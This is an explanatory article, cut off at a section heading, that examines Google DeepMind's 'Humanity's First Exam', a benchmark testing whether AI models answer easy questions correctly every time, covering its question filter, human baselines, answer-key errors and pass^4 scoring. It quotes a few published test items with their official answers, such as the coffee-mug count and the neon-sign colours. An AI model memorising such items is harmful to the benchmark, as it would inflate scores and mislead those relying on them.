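# Humanity's First Exam: Google DeepMind's Test of Whether AI Models Answer Easy Questions Correctly Every Time

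## What is Humanity's First Exam, and why was it made?

Humanity's First Exam (HFE) is a test of 544 easy questions for AI models. Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, released it on 24 November 2026. Some questions are plain text and others include a picture, and none requires expert knowledge. Unusually, a model passes only if it answers correctly every time, both on repeated tries at the same question and on close variants of it.

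*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), the technical report released with the test, explains how its nine authors built the test and gives the scores of 18 models. Six of the nine work at Google DeepMind, two at Google Cloud, which sells computing to businesses, and one at Google Research.

The exam is on Kaggle, a website where data scientists share datasets and compete to solve problems that companies and researchers post. Kaggle started in 2010, and Google has owned it since 2017. Google also uses it to host public tests of AI. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* introduced an arena on the site where models play strategy games against each other. In March 2026, Burnell and Kelly (2026), who also co-wrote the exam, used *Measuring progress toward AGI* to announce a $200,000 Kaggle contest for new tests of abilities such as attention and learning.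 For HFE, Kaggle hosts a public ranking of models, about a fifth of the questions, and a hackathon for people who can find more easy questions that models get wrong. Google wrote the exam, owns the site that hosts it, and makes several of the models that take it. Outsiders can inspect the published questions, but Google keeps the rest private so that nobody can train a model on them.

### Benchmarks, prompts and rollouts

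HFE is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known answers that every model attempts under the same rules so that people can compare the results. Benchmarks become less useful as models improve. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) reported in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that models already scored above 90% on popular benchmarks, and introduced a much harder one in response, Humanity's Last Exam. The name of Google's exam plays on that one.

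HFE tests large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and produce text in reply. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini run on them. A multimodal model can also take in other kinds of material, such as images. Developers usually offer both frontier models, which are their strongest, and fast-tier models, which are smaller, cheaper and quicker. HFE includes both. A prompt is one question put to a model, with or without an image, and a rollout is one complete attempt to answer it.

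Two rollouts of the same prompt can end differently. An LLM writes its answer in small pieces, each a word or part of a word. At every step, it computes a probability for each possible next piece, and the software usually picks one at random, favoring the more probable ones. Most of the resulting differences are harmless, such as "4" in one answer and "four" in another. But models often work through a question in writing before giving a final answer, and a bad pick early on can make that answer wrong.

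One of the published questions pairs a picture of coffee mugs with the text "How many coffee mugs in the forefront do not have steam rising from them?" The answer is 4. To answer correctly, one has to pick out the mugs at the front and count those without steam. Kelly and colleagues classify the question as object counting and report that multiple models, from different companies, fail it.

Suppose a model answers this question correctly nine times in ten. If it gets one try, it will probably pass. If it gets four tries and only the best one counts, it will almost certainly pass, because all four tries go wrong only once in 10,000 cases. But the chance of four right answers in a row is about 66%, and the chance of ten in a row is about 35%. Someone who ran the model on a thousand similar pictures, with the same error rate, would get about a hundred wrong counts and no indication of which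 ones were wrong.

### The jagged frontier

It is odd that mugs give these systems any trouble when one of them has helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model, Claude, and released it on 20 November 2026, four days before Google released the exam. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of an argument. By the next day, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematics library had certified that the code proves the hypothesis, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Kelly and colleagues mention Alpöge's work in the first sentence of their introduction,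 and in the second they describe models failing at things people consider routine.

Humanity's First Exam explains models' uneven abilities with the image of a "jagged frontier", a line around everything a model can do. If tasks were hard for models in the same order as they are for people, the line would be smooth, and a model that could manage hard proofs could also count mugs. Because the line is jagged, a difficult task can fall inside it and a trivial one outside.

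The image comes from a September 2023 working paper, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues. They ran a randomized trial with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some worked without AI, and others had GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026) reports the results. On a product-innovation exercise, consultants with GPT-4 worked about 25% faster, and human graders rated their work about 32% higher. The other exercise was a brand-strategy case in which GPT-4 missed a crucial clue in the interview notes. Of the consultants without AI, 84.5% reached the right answer, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting. Both exercises resembled the consultants' ordinary work, and the consultants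 had no obvious way to tell which one lay beyond the frontier.

Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, gave the idea its other common name. On 25 July 2024 he posted about "jagged intelligence", a term he said he had come up with. His example was a leading model that had just failed to identify the bigger number between 9.11 and 9.9. According to O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, Mollick replied within three minutes to point out the 2023 paper, and Karpathy admitted that he might have come across it. O'Toole concludes that the paper probably inspired the term. Metz (2026), in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, credits Karpathy, which seems fair for the phrase but not for the idea. The part of Karpathy's complaint that matters most to users, which Metz also quotes, is that some things work and some fail badly,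 "and it’s not always obvious which is which." Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that Kaggle used Karpathy's phrase when it announced HFE.

Jaggedness is always relative to people, according to Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a Google DeepMind paper from January that shares two authors with the HFE report. A model whose strengths and weaknesses followed the human pattern would count as smooth. They trace the underlying observation to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who noted in 1988 that high-level reasoning took machines little computation compared with low-level perception.

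Morris and colleagues also propose a way to measure jaggedness. They express the model's score on each task as a distance from the human average, in standard deviations, and then calculate how widely those distances spread across tasks. Their worked example uses only two tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the average of human experts on competition mathematics and 1.02 below the human average on visual puzzles, which gives an index of 1.50. The index fell to 0.91 for its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, mainly because the newer model had caught up on the puzzles.

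An index like this would miss the problem with the mugs because it uses one average score per task. A model that got every task right nine times in ten could be rated perfectly smooth. Jaggedness refers to differences in performance between tasks. HFE is partly about those differences, since it was built by looking for easy things that models get wrong, but it is also about differences between attempts at the same task.

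### The case for measuring a floor

Kelly and colleagues argue that most benchmarks measure what a model can do at its best (its capability ceiling) but not what it does every time (its reliability floor). These benchmarks use increasingly specialized tasks, and they either count the share of single attempts that succeed or give credit when any one of several attempts succeeds.

Counting the best of several attempts overstates an erratic model's reliability, and single attempts can fail to distinguish an erratic model from a consistent one. Suppose two models answer a hundred questions. Model A always gets the same 90 right and the other ten wrong, while Model B gets each question right nine times in ten. On single attempts, both score about 90%. Over four attempts, A scores 90% whether one right answer is enough or all four must be right, but B scores nearly 100% under the first rule and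 about 66% under the second.

Which of the two models is more useful depends on how easy the answers are to check. Alpöge produced the proof through months of repeated work with Claude, and failed attempts wasted little beyond time and computing, because Lean rejects a proof with a gap in it. For work like that, B is the better model and the ceiling is the right thing to measure. Nothing like Lean exists for checking a count of coffee mugs in a picture. Somebody has to look at the picture, and by then that person has the answer anyway. A would be the safer choice here, since its users could at least learn which ten questions not to ask it.

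Most of the users Kelly and colleagues have in mind are in the second position. They write that erratic performance is likely to leave people confused and frustrated about where models are worth using. Strong performance at a model's best is not enough for automated workflows or for urgent or critical tasks. People can use a model for these, they argue, only if they are highly confident that it will finish the job without failures.

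This also explains why the questions are easy. When a model misses a research-level problem, the problem may be too hard for it, or it may have made an error on one it can solve. Few people would have relied on that answer without checking it anyway. With the mugs, people expect perfect consistency, so any miss counts against the model's reliability. People are also most tempted to hand easy tasks to a model and stop checking its work.

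None of these ideas is wholly new. Salesforce, the business-software company, has also complained that average scores on hard benchmarks obscure a model's worst-case performance on simpler tasks. Some researchers had already built benchmarks that repeat the same task several times, and others had tested whether models cope with small changes to a question. Kelly and colleagues credit this work, and their way of scoring repeated attempts builds on a 2024 paper by Yao and colleagues. To the knowledge of Kelly and colleagues, no earlier frontier benchmark tests both repetition and small changes on elementary tasks, with images as well as text.

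The weakest step in Kelly and colleagues' argument is their claim that failures on elementary tasks are a by-product of how people design evaluations. Presumably they mean that developers improve whatever benchmarks measure, and benchmarks have measured the hardest tasks models can do. That may well be part of the explanation, but Morris and colleagues describe jaggedness as a structural property of current model designs and of the way developers scale them up. If they are right, a benchmark of easy questions will expose the failures without necessarily helping anyone fix them. Scores from a single round of testing cannot decide between the two explanations, because a model would get easy questions wrong in either case. The benchmark is still worth having, since users need to know how reliable models are on easy tasks, whatever causes the failures.

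In HFE, reliability means consistently correct output and does not include whether a service stays online. Every task is a single question with a single reply. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, notes that the models had no web search and could not run code, so a wrong answer reflects the model itself and not a tool. Longer tasks, in which a model takes many steps and uses other software, raise the same worry about consistency, but HFE does not test them.

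Within those limits, Kelly and colleagues set out to answer three questions:

1. How low is the reliability floor? They want to know how often leading models fail at elementary tasks, and how far the floor differs between larger and smaller models.
2. How wide is the gap between ceiling and floor? A wide gap would suggest that models have the ability they need and fail to use it consistently. A low ceiling would suggest that they lack the ability.
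3. Where do the failures concentrate, and does it help to let a model reason for longer before it answers? This includes asking whether models stumble on the same questions as people.

The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right and could solve every family (a question and its three close variants) within four tries. On average, though, they got only 85.8% of families right every time.

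## How were the questions chosen?

That 85.8% depends heavily on which questions went into the exam. Kelly and colleagues wrote easy questions of kinds that models had already struggled with, and kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once, so models would score higher on a random selection of easy questions.

### From viral failures to 23 skills

When a company releases a leading model, people post its silliest mistakes on X and Reddit. Karpathy's example of the model that could not compare 9.11 with 9.9 was a post of this kind. Kelly and colleagues began by collecting widely shared ones, which covered five broad areas:

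- logical reasoning
- visual perception
- basic arithmetic and counting
- constraint adherence, which means obeying explicit rules about the answer, such as a ban on a certain word
- false-premise questions, which assume something untrue (for example, "Why did Napoleon win at Waterloo?")

Kelly and colleagues left out requests to generate an image. They wanted text answers they could grade objectively, and people can disagree about whether a picture is right.

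Next they assembled a pilot set of 500 prompts from social media, public lists of model failures and elementary-level reasoning exams. The pilot showed that the five areas were too coarse, because a single prompt often required several skills. For example, if a question shows a photo of a menu and asks for the total price of two dishes, a wrong answer could come from misreading a price or from adding badly, and the answer alone may not show which. So Kelly and colleagues labeled the pilot prompts with the specific abilities they required and grouped similar ones into 23 narrower subcategories, each meant to cover one skill.

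They then wrote new questions for each subcategory, because newer models may have learned the answers to viral questions from posts about them.

### What a question had to pass

Each new question was a candidate seed prompt, the original question from which a family is built. It had to test a single skill, so that a failure would point to a particular weakness.

A question also had to be one that at least one model got wrong. In May and June 2026, Kelly and colleagues tested the candidate questions on a "calibration panel" of five models: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Each model answered each question four times, and one wrong answer in the 20 attempts was enough to meet the requirement.

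Finally, a candidate needed a yes on each of three review tags, which Kelly and colleagues call "virality criteria":

- **Simplicity:** it is easy to explain both the task and how the model went wrong.
- **Relatability:** people can easily solve it by looking or by using common sense, without expertise.
- **Shock Value:** a leading model's failure looks absurd, given what else the model can do.

A request to multiply two 30-digit numbers would presumably fail on Relatability, because few people find that easy. A question about whether a sofa is teal or turquoise would probably fail on Shock Value, because people disagree about that too.

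Shock Value is an odd thing to select for, because how a mistake looks has little to do with how often models make it or how much harm it does. If models miss two questions equally often and the misses are equally harmful to users, only the one with the more embarrassing failure gets in. The best defense of the tag is that people are least likely to check a model's work on tasks where a failure would astonish them. But the tag leaves a lot to the reviewers' taste, and people may stop finding a failure shocking once they have seen it a few times.

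Altogether, 321 seed prompts met all the requirements.

### From 321 seeds to 136 families

The finished exam has 136 families, each built from one seed, so about 42% of the 321 seeds were used. Faisal reports that for every seed in the final set, at least three of four human raters answered correctly. This check may explain why some of the other seeds were dropped.

The number of subcategories also fell, from 23 to 20. One of the three left without any families is structural analogies, which are questions of the form "A is to B as C is to D." The 321 seeds covered all 23 subcategories, so panel models had made errors in every one, and these three must have lost their seeds at a later stage.

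The first six subcategories in Kelly and colleagues' list account for 30 of the 136 families:

| Subcategory | What it tests | Input | Families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic and symbolic execution | Rearranging symbols by a rule, whatever the symbols mean | Text | 8 |
| Analogical reasoning (structural) | Spotting that two pairs of things are related in the same way | Text, or text and image | 0 |
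| Causal and counterfactual reasoning | Cause and effect, and "what if" questions | Text, or text and image | 2 |
| Commonsense and physical reasoning | Simple physics, such as gravity, and knowing that hidden objects still exist | Text, or text and image | 4 |
| Constraint satisfaction | Obeying strict bans or format rules that go against the model's habits | Text | 13 |
| General arithmetic and calculation | Simple sums with whole numbers or money | Text | 3 |

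At least 73 of the other 106 families have images, including the one with the coffee mugs. Rojas counts 79 families with images and 57 with text only overall, and at most six of the image families can belong to the subcategories in the table.

The family counts do not reflect how often people ask each kind of question. Constraint satisfaction has more than four times as many families as arithmetic, and so more than four times the weight in the overall score, but it seems unlikely that people give models strict formatting puzzles four times as often as they ask for sums. Leading models probably make few mistakes on small sums by now, in which case few arithmetic candidates would have got past the panel.

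### Variants and the neon sign

According to Faisal, the three variants in each family change the seed's wording, objects or layout, but keep the same underlying logic.

One of the published families is about a neon sign. In the example that Kelly and colleagues print, the model sees a picture of the sign and has to name the color of the third letter of each word, in order, separated by semicolons. The right answer for this five-word sign is "green; yellow; white; blue; blue". Under Faisal's rule, a variant might use different words, arrange the same words differently, or ask about the second letter instead of the third, and anyone who can answer one of these can answer the others.

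The variants make it harder for a model to pass by luck. A model might get one sign right because it correctly guessed a color it could not make out, or because that sign was unusually easy to read. It would need much more luck to get four versions right. Variants also make memorizing answers less useful, since knowing the colors on one sign does not help with a sign that has other colors.

Kelly and colleagues classify the neon sign question as color identification, but it seems to test several skills. The model has to read the words, find the third letter of each, recognize its color and keep the colors in order. If it wrongly gives "red" for the last word, it may have picked the wrong letter or misjudged the color of the right one. The 23 subcategories were supposed to solve this problem. The ambiguity is a reason to be cautious about conclusions drawn from the subcategories, such as that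 a model is bad with colors, though it does not affect the overall score, which counts an answer as wrong whatever the cause.

### What the filter does to the scores

Kelly and colleagues required at least one panel error so that they could exclude questions every model already answers correctly. If all 18 models give 16 correct answers out of 16 on a family, running it costs money without showing any difference between the models. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* describes a similar filter for *Humanity's Last Exam*, which rejected questions that leading models answered correctly.

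The drawback is that the scores are not failure rates for everyday questions. To see why, suppose that every attempt at a certain question has the same chance *p* of failing, and that the attempts are independent. All 20 panel attempts succeed with probability (1 − *p*)^20, so the question gets past the panel with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^20. If *p* is 2%, this comes to 33%. Other values of *p* give:

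| Chance that one attempt fails | Chance of at least one failure in 20 |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% |
| 0.5% | 10% |
| 2% | 33% |
| 5% | 64% |
| 10% | 88% |
| 20% | 99% |

A single unlucky mistake is enough to get a question in, but the filter still changes the mix of questions a great deal. A question that models miss one time in five is almost certain to get in, while one they miss one time in a thousand is almost certain to stay out.

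Any filter of this kind raises the average failure rate as long as models fail some questions more often than others. In an invented example with 1,000 candidate questions, models fail 0.5% of the time on 900 of them and 20% of the time on the other 100, for an average failure rate of about 2.5%. The filter keeps about 86 questions from the first group and 99 from the second. The average failure rate on the remaining questions is about 11%, more than four times as high, although the models have not changed.

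The selection also started well before the panel. People post a model's absurd mistakes but not the thousands of ordinary questions it got right, so the posts were already a skewed sample. The pilot then drew partly on public lists of failures. Even without the panel, Kelly and colleagues would have been writing questions in areas where models were known to be weak.

However, the panel's mistakes do not count toward the results, because the 18 models answered the questions afresh. If a question was included because of a one-in-a-thousand error, models will still answer it correctly almost every time. The error requirement also applied to seeds, and three quarters of the prompts are variants. A variant probably shares some of its seed's difficulty, but changing a detail of the picture or wording may remove any difficulty that detail caused.

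The selection matters most for interpreting the five best models' average of 85.8%. If Kelly and colleagues had added to the 136 families another 864 that these models always get right, for a total of 1,000, the same models making the same mistakes would have averaged about 98.1%. Nobody has established how many such questions a test should include, so neither number is the reliability of AI on easy questions.

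If all 18 models always got the added families right, their order would stay the same, but the differences between them would shrink to about a seventh of their current size. This is a good argument for using the filter to compare models, but it doesn't justify quoting the resulting scores as if they described ordinary use.

Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, writes that the best model still fails about one in thirteen easy questions when asked repeatedly. But that figure is the share of question families the model failed, and a model fails a family if it gets any one of 16 answers wrong. The figure also covers only families whose seeds at least one model had already got wrong. Someone who asks the same model thirteen easy questions should therefore not expect it to get one wrong. Estimating how often the model gets such questions wrong would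 require checking its answers to a random sample of the easy questions people really ask.

The filter could also make newer models look better than they are. Kelly and colleagues ran the panel about five months before they released the exam, and new models have come out since. If a new model has a weakness that none of the panel models had, questions that would expose it probably did not get in, because the panel answered them correctly. This effect is likely smaller than the others, since new models usually improve on old ones. Still, the exam is better suited to showing whether old weaknesses persist than to finding new ones.

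### Could the panel have tilted the ranking?

Two of the panel's models came from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. That gave Google and Anthropic eight attempts each at every candidate question, and OpenAI four. If each attempt had a 2% chance of failing, Google's models would make at least one error on about 15% of candidates, as would Anthropic's, while OpenAI's model would do so on only about 8%. The exam would then include more questions missed by each of those two companies' models than by OpenAI's.

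This would bias the ranking only if a company's newer models tend to miss the same questions as its older ones. That is plausible, since developers carry over data and training methods from one model to the next. If Gemini 3.1 Pro often loses track of which objects are in front, a later Gemini may too, and having more Gemini models on the panel will lead to more questions of that kind. The exam would then be slightly easier for OpenAI's models, and might be easier still for models from a company with none on the panel. But if the panel's errors were random, the chosen questions would be no harder for one company's models than for another's.

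The models' error rates also matter, not just the number of models per company. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is a fast-tier model, and it may have made more errors than the other four. Suppose it missed 10% of the time and the others 1%. About 44% of candidates would pass the panel, two thirds of them only because of Flash-Lite's errors. The exam would then consist largely of questions that are difficult for one small Google model. These might be especially hard for Google's other small models, or for small models in general, which would widen the gap between tiers more than the gap between companies.

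The published ranking is consistent with a bias in favor of OpenAI's models but is weak evidence of one. Rojas reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol came first and second, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon third, but the order would be the same if OpenAI's models were simply more reliable. The viral posts that Kelly and colleagues collected at the start may also have introduced a bias against OpenAI's models. ChatGPT is very widely used, so many of the posts may have been about OpenAI's mistakes, and the subcategories may therefore lean toward its models' weaknesses.

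There is no evidence so far that the panel's makeup changed the models' ranking. Google could probably check this if it recorded which panel models missed which seeds. It could rank the 18 models separately on the families whose seeds GPT-5.5 missed and on the families whose seeds only Google's or Anthropic's models missed. If OpenAI's lead were much smaller on the first group, the panel would be a likely cause, but if the lead were about the same on both, the panel probably made little difference.

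## Are the questions easy for people?

The panel could show only that models sometimes miss the seed questions. Those misses are surprising only if people find the questions easy. At least three of the four human raters got each final seed right, and Faisal reports that the raters averaged 90.8% accuracy on a single attempt.

The best models made fewer mistakes than the average rater, who got about one answer in 11 wrong. Faisal gives single-attempt scores of 97.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra (about one wrong answer in 45), 97.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 96.8% for Gemini 4 Neon. These results fit poorly with the exam's premise that models fail at things people find easy.

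### How fair is the comparison?

If four raters answered each of the 136 seeds once, they gave 544 answers, about 494 right and 50 wrong. No seed had more than one wrong answer, so about 50 seeds, more than a third of the total, had one wrong answer out of four.

The selection of seeds should have favored people. A seed qualified only if at least one model got it wrong, and the final set has no seeds that two or more raters missed. If the makers used the check to remove such seeds, 90.8% is probably a little too high. If every rater had the same chance of missing any question, a miss rate of about 13% would produce the 50 mistakes after those seeds were removed, and new raters would score about 87% on the final set.

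The comparison may favor the models, because their scores cover all 544 prompts, while Faisal mentions human answers only for the seeds, which may be harder for models than the variants are. But this can't explain Astra's lead. Even if all its mistakes had been on seeds, it would have scored about 91.2% on the seeds, still slightly above the raters.

A bigger problem is that we can learn little about people in general from the average. Faisal does not say who the raters were, how long they had, whether they could enlarge the pictures, or whether the same four people answered every question. If the same four did, the average could come from three careful people scoring 96% and a careless one scoring 75%. The careful three would then be about as accurate as the leading models.

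Weak human baselines are common in AI research. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, cite a review that found samples that were small or chosen for convenience, people and models taking different versions of a test, and no estimate of uncertainty. They would prefer to rate each question by the share of the world's population that could answer it. To estimate that share, they start from tests with a published human success rate for every question, such as international school assessments and ReliabilityBench, a set of tasks that tests language models' reliability. They then have a language model adjust each rate to estimate how the whole world would do, not just the people who took the test.

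Using a language model to predict how people would do is an odd basis for comparing people with models, although Romero and colleagues report small errors when they tested this on groups with known results. But a success rate from many people is more informative than three right answers out of four. A question that half of all people would miss has a 31% chance of passing HFE's check, and one that 30% would miss has a 65% chance. The high average suggests that few such questions got in, but four answers per question are too few to identify them.

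### What "easy" would have to mean

Kelly and colleagues write in their abstract that "humans can easily solve" these tasks, and later make the weaker claim that a majority of people can complete them. The raters' answers support the weaker claim, at least for the seeds.

The raters' results don't show that any given person can answer nearly all of the questions, since the average rater would miss 12 or 13 of the 136 seeds. Rojas goes further and compares the exam's material to questions "a child could answer". That may be true of many of them, but a test on adults would not establish it.

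The answers also don't show that a person would get all 16 answers in a family right, as the exam requires of models. Faisal gives no human score under this rule, but the single-attempt figure limits how high it could be. Passing a family requires getting its seed right, so the average rater could pass at most 90.8% of families. Astra passed 92.4%, so these figures don't put people ahead, though with only 136 families the difference is too small to mean much.

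The human score would probably be lower than the 91% limit. If people made mistakes at random on 9.2% of answers, they would get 16 in a row right only 21% of the time. That figure is surely too low, because mistakes tend to cluster on particular questions and people would remember some of their earlier answers. Astra, for example, passed more than the roughly 70% of families it would have passed if its mistakes had been spread evenly. So the average rater's score could be almost anywhere between 21% and 91%, a range that includes the five best models' average of 85.8%. The weakest of the 18 models, at 18.6%, is probably less consistent than people are, but this evidence doesn't show that the leading models are.

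### Were the raters just careless?

Many of the raters' 50 mistakes were plausibly lapses of attention. Someone working through a long list of questions might miscount the coffee mugs, and would notice if asked to look again. But the five best models could solve every family within four tries, so most of their mistakes would also disappear on another attempt. HFE exists to penalize that kind of mistake, and it is hard to see why it should count against models but not people.

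The reply is stronger as a claim about what people can do when they care about the result. People slow down when a mistake would be serious, and they often know when they are unsure. The raters may have had little reason to slow down or consider how sure they were. Still, care would not prevent every mistake. For example, a color-blind rater could name the wrong colors for the neon sign however carefully they looked at it.

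An experiment could test this. A few dozen people would answer every prompt in a sample of families four times, in shuffled order, with a week or more between sessions so they forget their earlier answers. Half of them would also have to check each answer before submitting it, and would earn a bonus for every family with 16 right answers. If the people with the bonus passed nearly every family, lapses would explain most of the raters' mistakes, and Kelly and colleagues could fairly say that people can answer the questions reliably. If the same people kept missing the same questions, either those questions would be hard for them or the official answers would be wrong.

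### Wrong and ambiguous answer keys

HFE's scoring makes errors in the answer key (the list of official answers) unusually damaging. A wrong key on one prompt lowers a model's single-attempt score by at most 0.18 percentage points. But it also makes a model that answers correctly fail the whole family, which lowers its family-level score by 0.74 points. Astra failed the equivalent of about ten families, so ten wrong keys in ten different families could account for its entire shortfall.

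Plainly wrong answer keys are probably rare in HFE. The raters would have disagreed with them, at least on the seeds. The models' scores also suggest this. Rojas reports that the top twelve models scored between 99.3% and 100% when one correct answer across repeated tries was enough. If a model must match the key on all four prompts to get this credit, very few keys can be ones that a sensible answer would never match.

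Ambiguous questions are harder to rule out. If one coffee mug is slightly behind the front row, some people will count it as "in the forefront" and others won't. A model that includes the mug on one try and leaves it out on the next will match the answer key only some of the time. The exam would count this as unreliability, although both answers are defensible.

Older benchmarks contain many questions like this. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, examined 15 of them, most of which researchers had largely stopped using because models scored so well. The usual view was that the remaining mistakes were mostly due to errors in the benchmarks. To check this, Vendrow and colleagues gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answer keys, removed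 questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or impossible to answer, and called the revised versions "platinum" benchmarks.

The usual view was about half right. Faults in the benchmark caused 77% of the models' mistakes on SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic word problems, and 48% on GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school math problems. Questions about pictures were the worst. Vendrow and colleagues kept only 248 of 600 questions from a benchmark called VQA v2.0. One rejected question asked whether a baby had socks on, which was impossible to tell from the photo. These counts are minimums, because nobody inspected a question if every model's answer matched the answer key.

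But almost every model still made real mistakes after the cleaning. One version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly divided 4,422 students by 6 seats per bus to get 737 buses, then rounded up to 738 although nothing was left over. It did this on 20% of similar problems with a prime number as the answer. A faulty answer key can't explain this pattern, which is the kind of failure HFE is designed to find.

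Later audits have mostly found more faults:

- *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) adds faulty grading to the list of problems, since a program can misread a correct answer. Many GSM8K keys also turned out to treat percentage growth as if it were a straight line.
- According to *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026), about 42% of the questions checked in two logic datasets had errors. Correcting them raised models' accuracy by 11 to 23 points.
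- In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), auditors of three sets of physics questions blamed the benchmark or its grading for 148 of the 152 cases they examined, and the model for only four.
- *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) covers 16 systems that turn plain questions into database queries. Correcting the benchmark moved them by an average of five places in the ranking.

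Most of these tasks are much harder to write and check than a question about mugs, so HFE's error rate should be far lower. Errors are still a concern because HFE selected its seeds for model failures. A correct answer counts as a failure when the answer key is wrong, so a filter that keeps failures also collects bad keys.

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) measured this effect on ImageNet, a large collection of photos with a label for the object in each. People had relabeled 50,000 of the photos, and 11.1% of the original labels turned out to be wrong. That share rose to 28% among photos that one particular image classifier got wrong, and to 61% among photos that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong. HFE's filter is closer to the single-classifier case, since one error in 20 attempts was enough for a question to pass it.

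Human checks seem to help. To build ImageNet-A, people picked the clear pictures from a set of photos that a classifier had gotten wrong. Guo found wrong labels on about 10% of a sample, no more than in ImageNet as a whole. The human check isn't the only reason, because ImageNet-A also allowed only 200 of the usual 1,000 labels, and a filter collects fewer errors when there are fewer labels. Still, the result is encouraging for HFE's seeds. People may not have checked the variants, but a variant also didn't have to fool a model to be included.

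Counting questions deserve a closer look than most. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected test of questions about long documents, did not fully audit its counting questions, which it describes as among the hardest to verify.

Google could look for ambiguous questions in HFE by comparing the raters' 50 or so wrong answers with the models' wrong answers to the same seeds. If a rater and several models all counted five mugs where the answer key has four, the question probably has two reasonable readings. Outsiders can check the 112 published prompts themselves, which takes time but no expertise. Even if all of those were sound, some of the 432 hidden prompts could be bad. If a dozen bad prompts were scattered at random through the exam, there would be about a 6% chance that none of them was published.

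## How does the exam score consistency?

A model earns full credit for a family by giving 16 right answers, four to each of the four prompts. Faisal reports that Google ran every prompt six times, for 3,264 attempts per model, rather than running each one four times and counting the families without a mistake. The published score is an estimate of how often a model would get all 16 answers right.

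### From six attempts to four

For a single prompt, pass@1 is the chance that one attempt is correct. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k are correct. When k = 1, both equal pass@1. As k grows, pass@k rises or stays the same, while pass^k falls or stays the same.

The caret in pass^4 is part of the name and does not mean "to the power of", although Rojas describes the exam's measure as "family pass to the fourth power". A model that always gets the same 90 of 100 questions right has a pass^4 of 90%, not the 66% that raising 90% to the fourth power would give.

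Testers estimate these chances from a record of attempts. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, give the formulas for a model that made n attempts at a prompt and got c of them right:

- pass@1 = c / n
- pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k things out of n, so six attempts contain C(6, 4) = 15 different sets of four. The pass^4 estimate is the share of those sets in which all four answers are right, and the pass@4 estimate is the share in which at least one is right.

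| Right answers out of 6 | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 83% | 100% | 33% |
| 4 | 67% | 100% | 7% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 33% | 93% | 0% |
| 1 | 17% | 67% | 0% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Five right answers out of six give only 33%, because four answers picked at random from the six are all right only if the wrong one is among the two left out. The chance of that is two in six.

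A simpler method would be to raise the observed share of right answers to the fourth power, which gives 48% for five out of six, but this overestimates consistency on average. Suppose a model gets a prompt right 90% of the time, so its chance of four right answers in a row is 65.6%. Over many batches of six attempts, the simpler method would average 72.3%, while the formula for pass^4 would average exactly 65.6%.

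Four attempts would also give the right score on average, but every prompt would then score either 0% or 100%. The two extra attempts allow scores in between, so luck matters less. For the prompt with 90% accuracy, they reduce the typical error of the estimate by about a fifth.

### Scoring a family

Family pass^4 is the chance that a model gets all four attempts right at each of the family's four prompts. Since attempts at different prompts are separate runs, it can be estimated by multiplying the four prompts' pass^4 estimates. The overall score is the average over the 136 families.

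The published scores fit this kind of partial credit. If each family either passed or failed, the best model's 92.4% would be impossible, because 125 passes would give 91.9% and 126 would give 92.6%. The lowest score, 18.6%, doesn't match a whole number of families either.

Suppose a model gets 6, 6, 6 and 5 right answers out of 6 on the four neon signs. Its single-attempt accuracy is 23/24, or 95.8%. Its family pass^4 is

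1 × 1 × 1 × 5/15 = 33%.

If the model answers the last sign correctly 4 times instead of 5, single-attempt accuracy drops only to 91.7%, but family pass^4 drops to 1/15, or 7%. If the two mistakes were on different signs, family pass^4 would be 1/3 × 1/3, or 11%.

A single wrong answer in an otherwise perfect family therefore lowers that family's score by two thirds and the overall score by 0.49 percentage points. It lowers single-attempt accuracy by 0.03 points, a sixteenth as much.

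### What counts as solving a family once?

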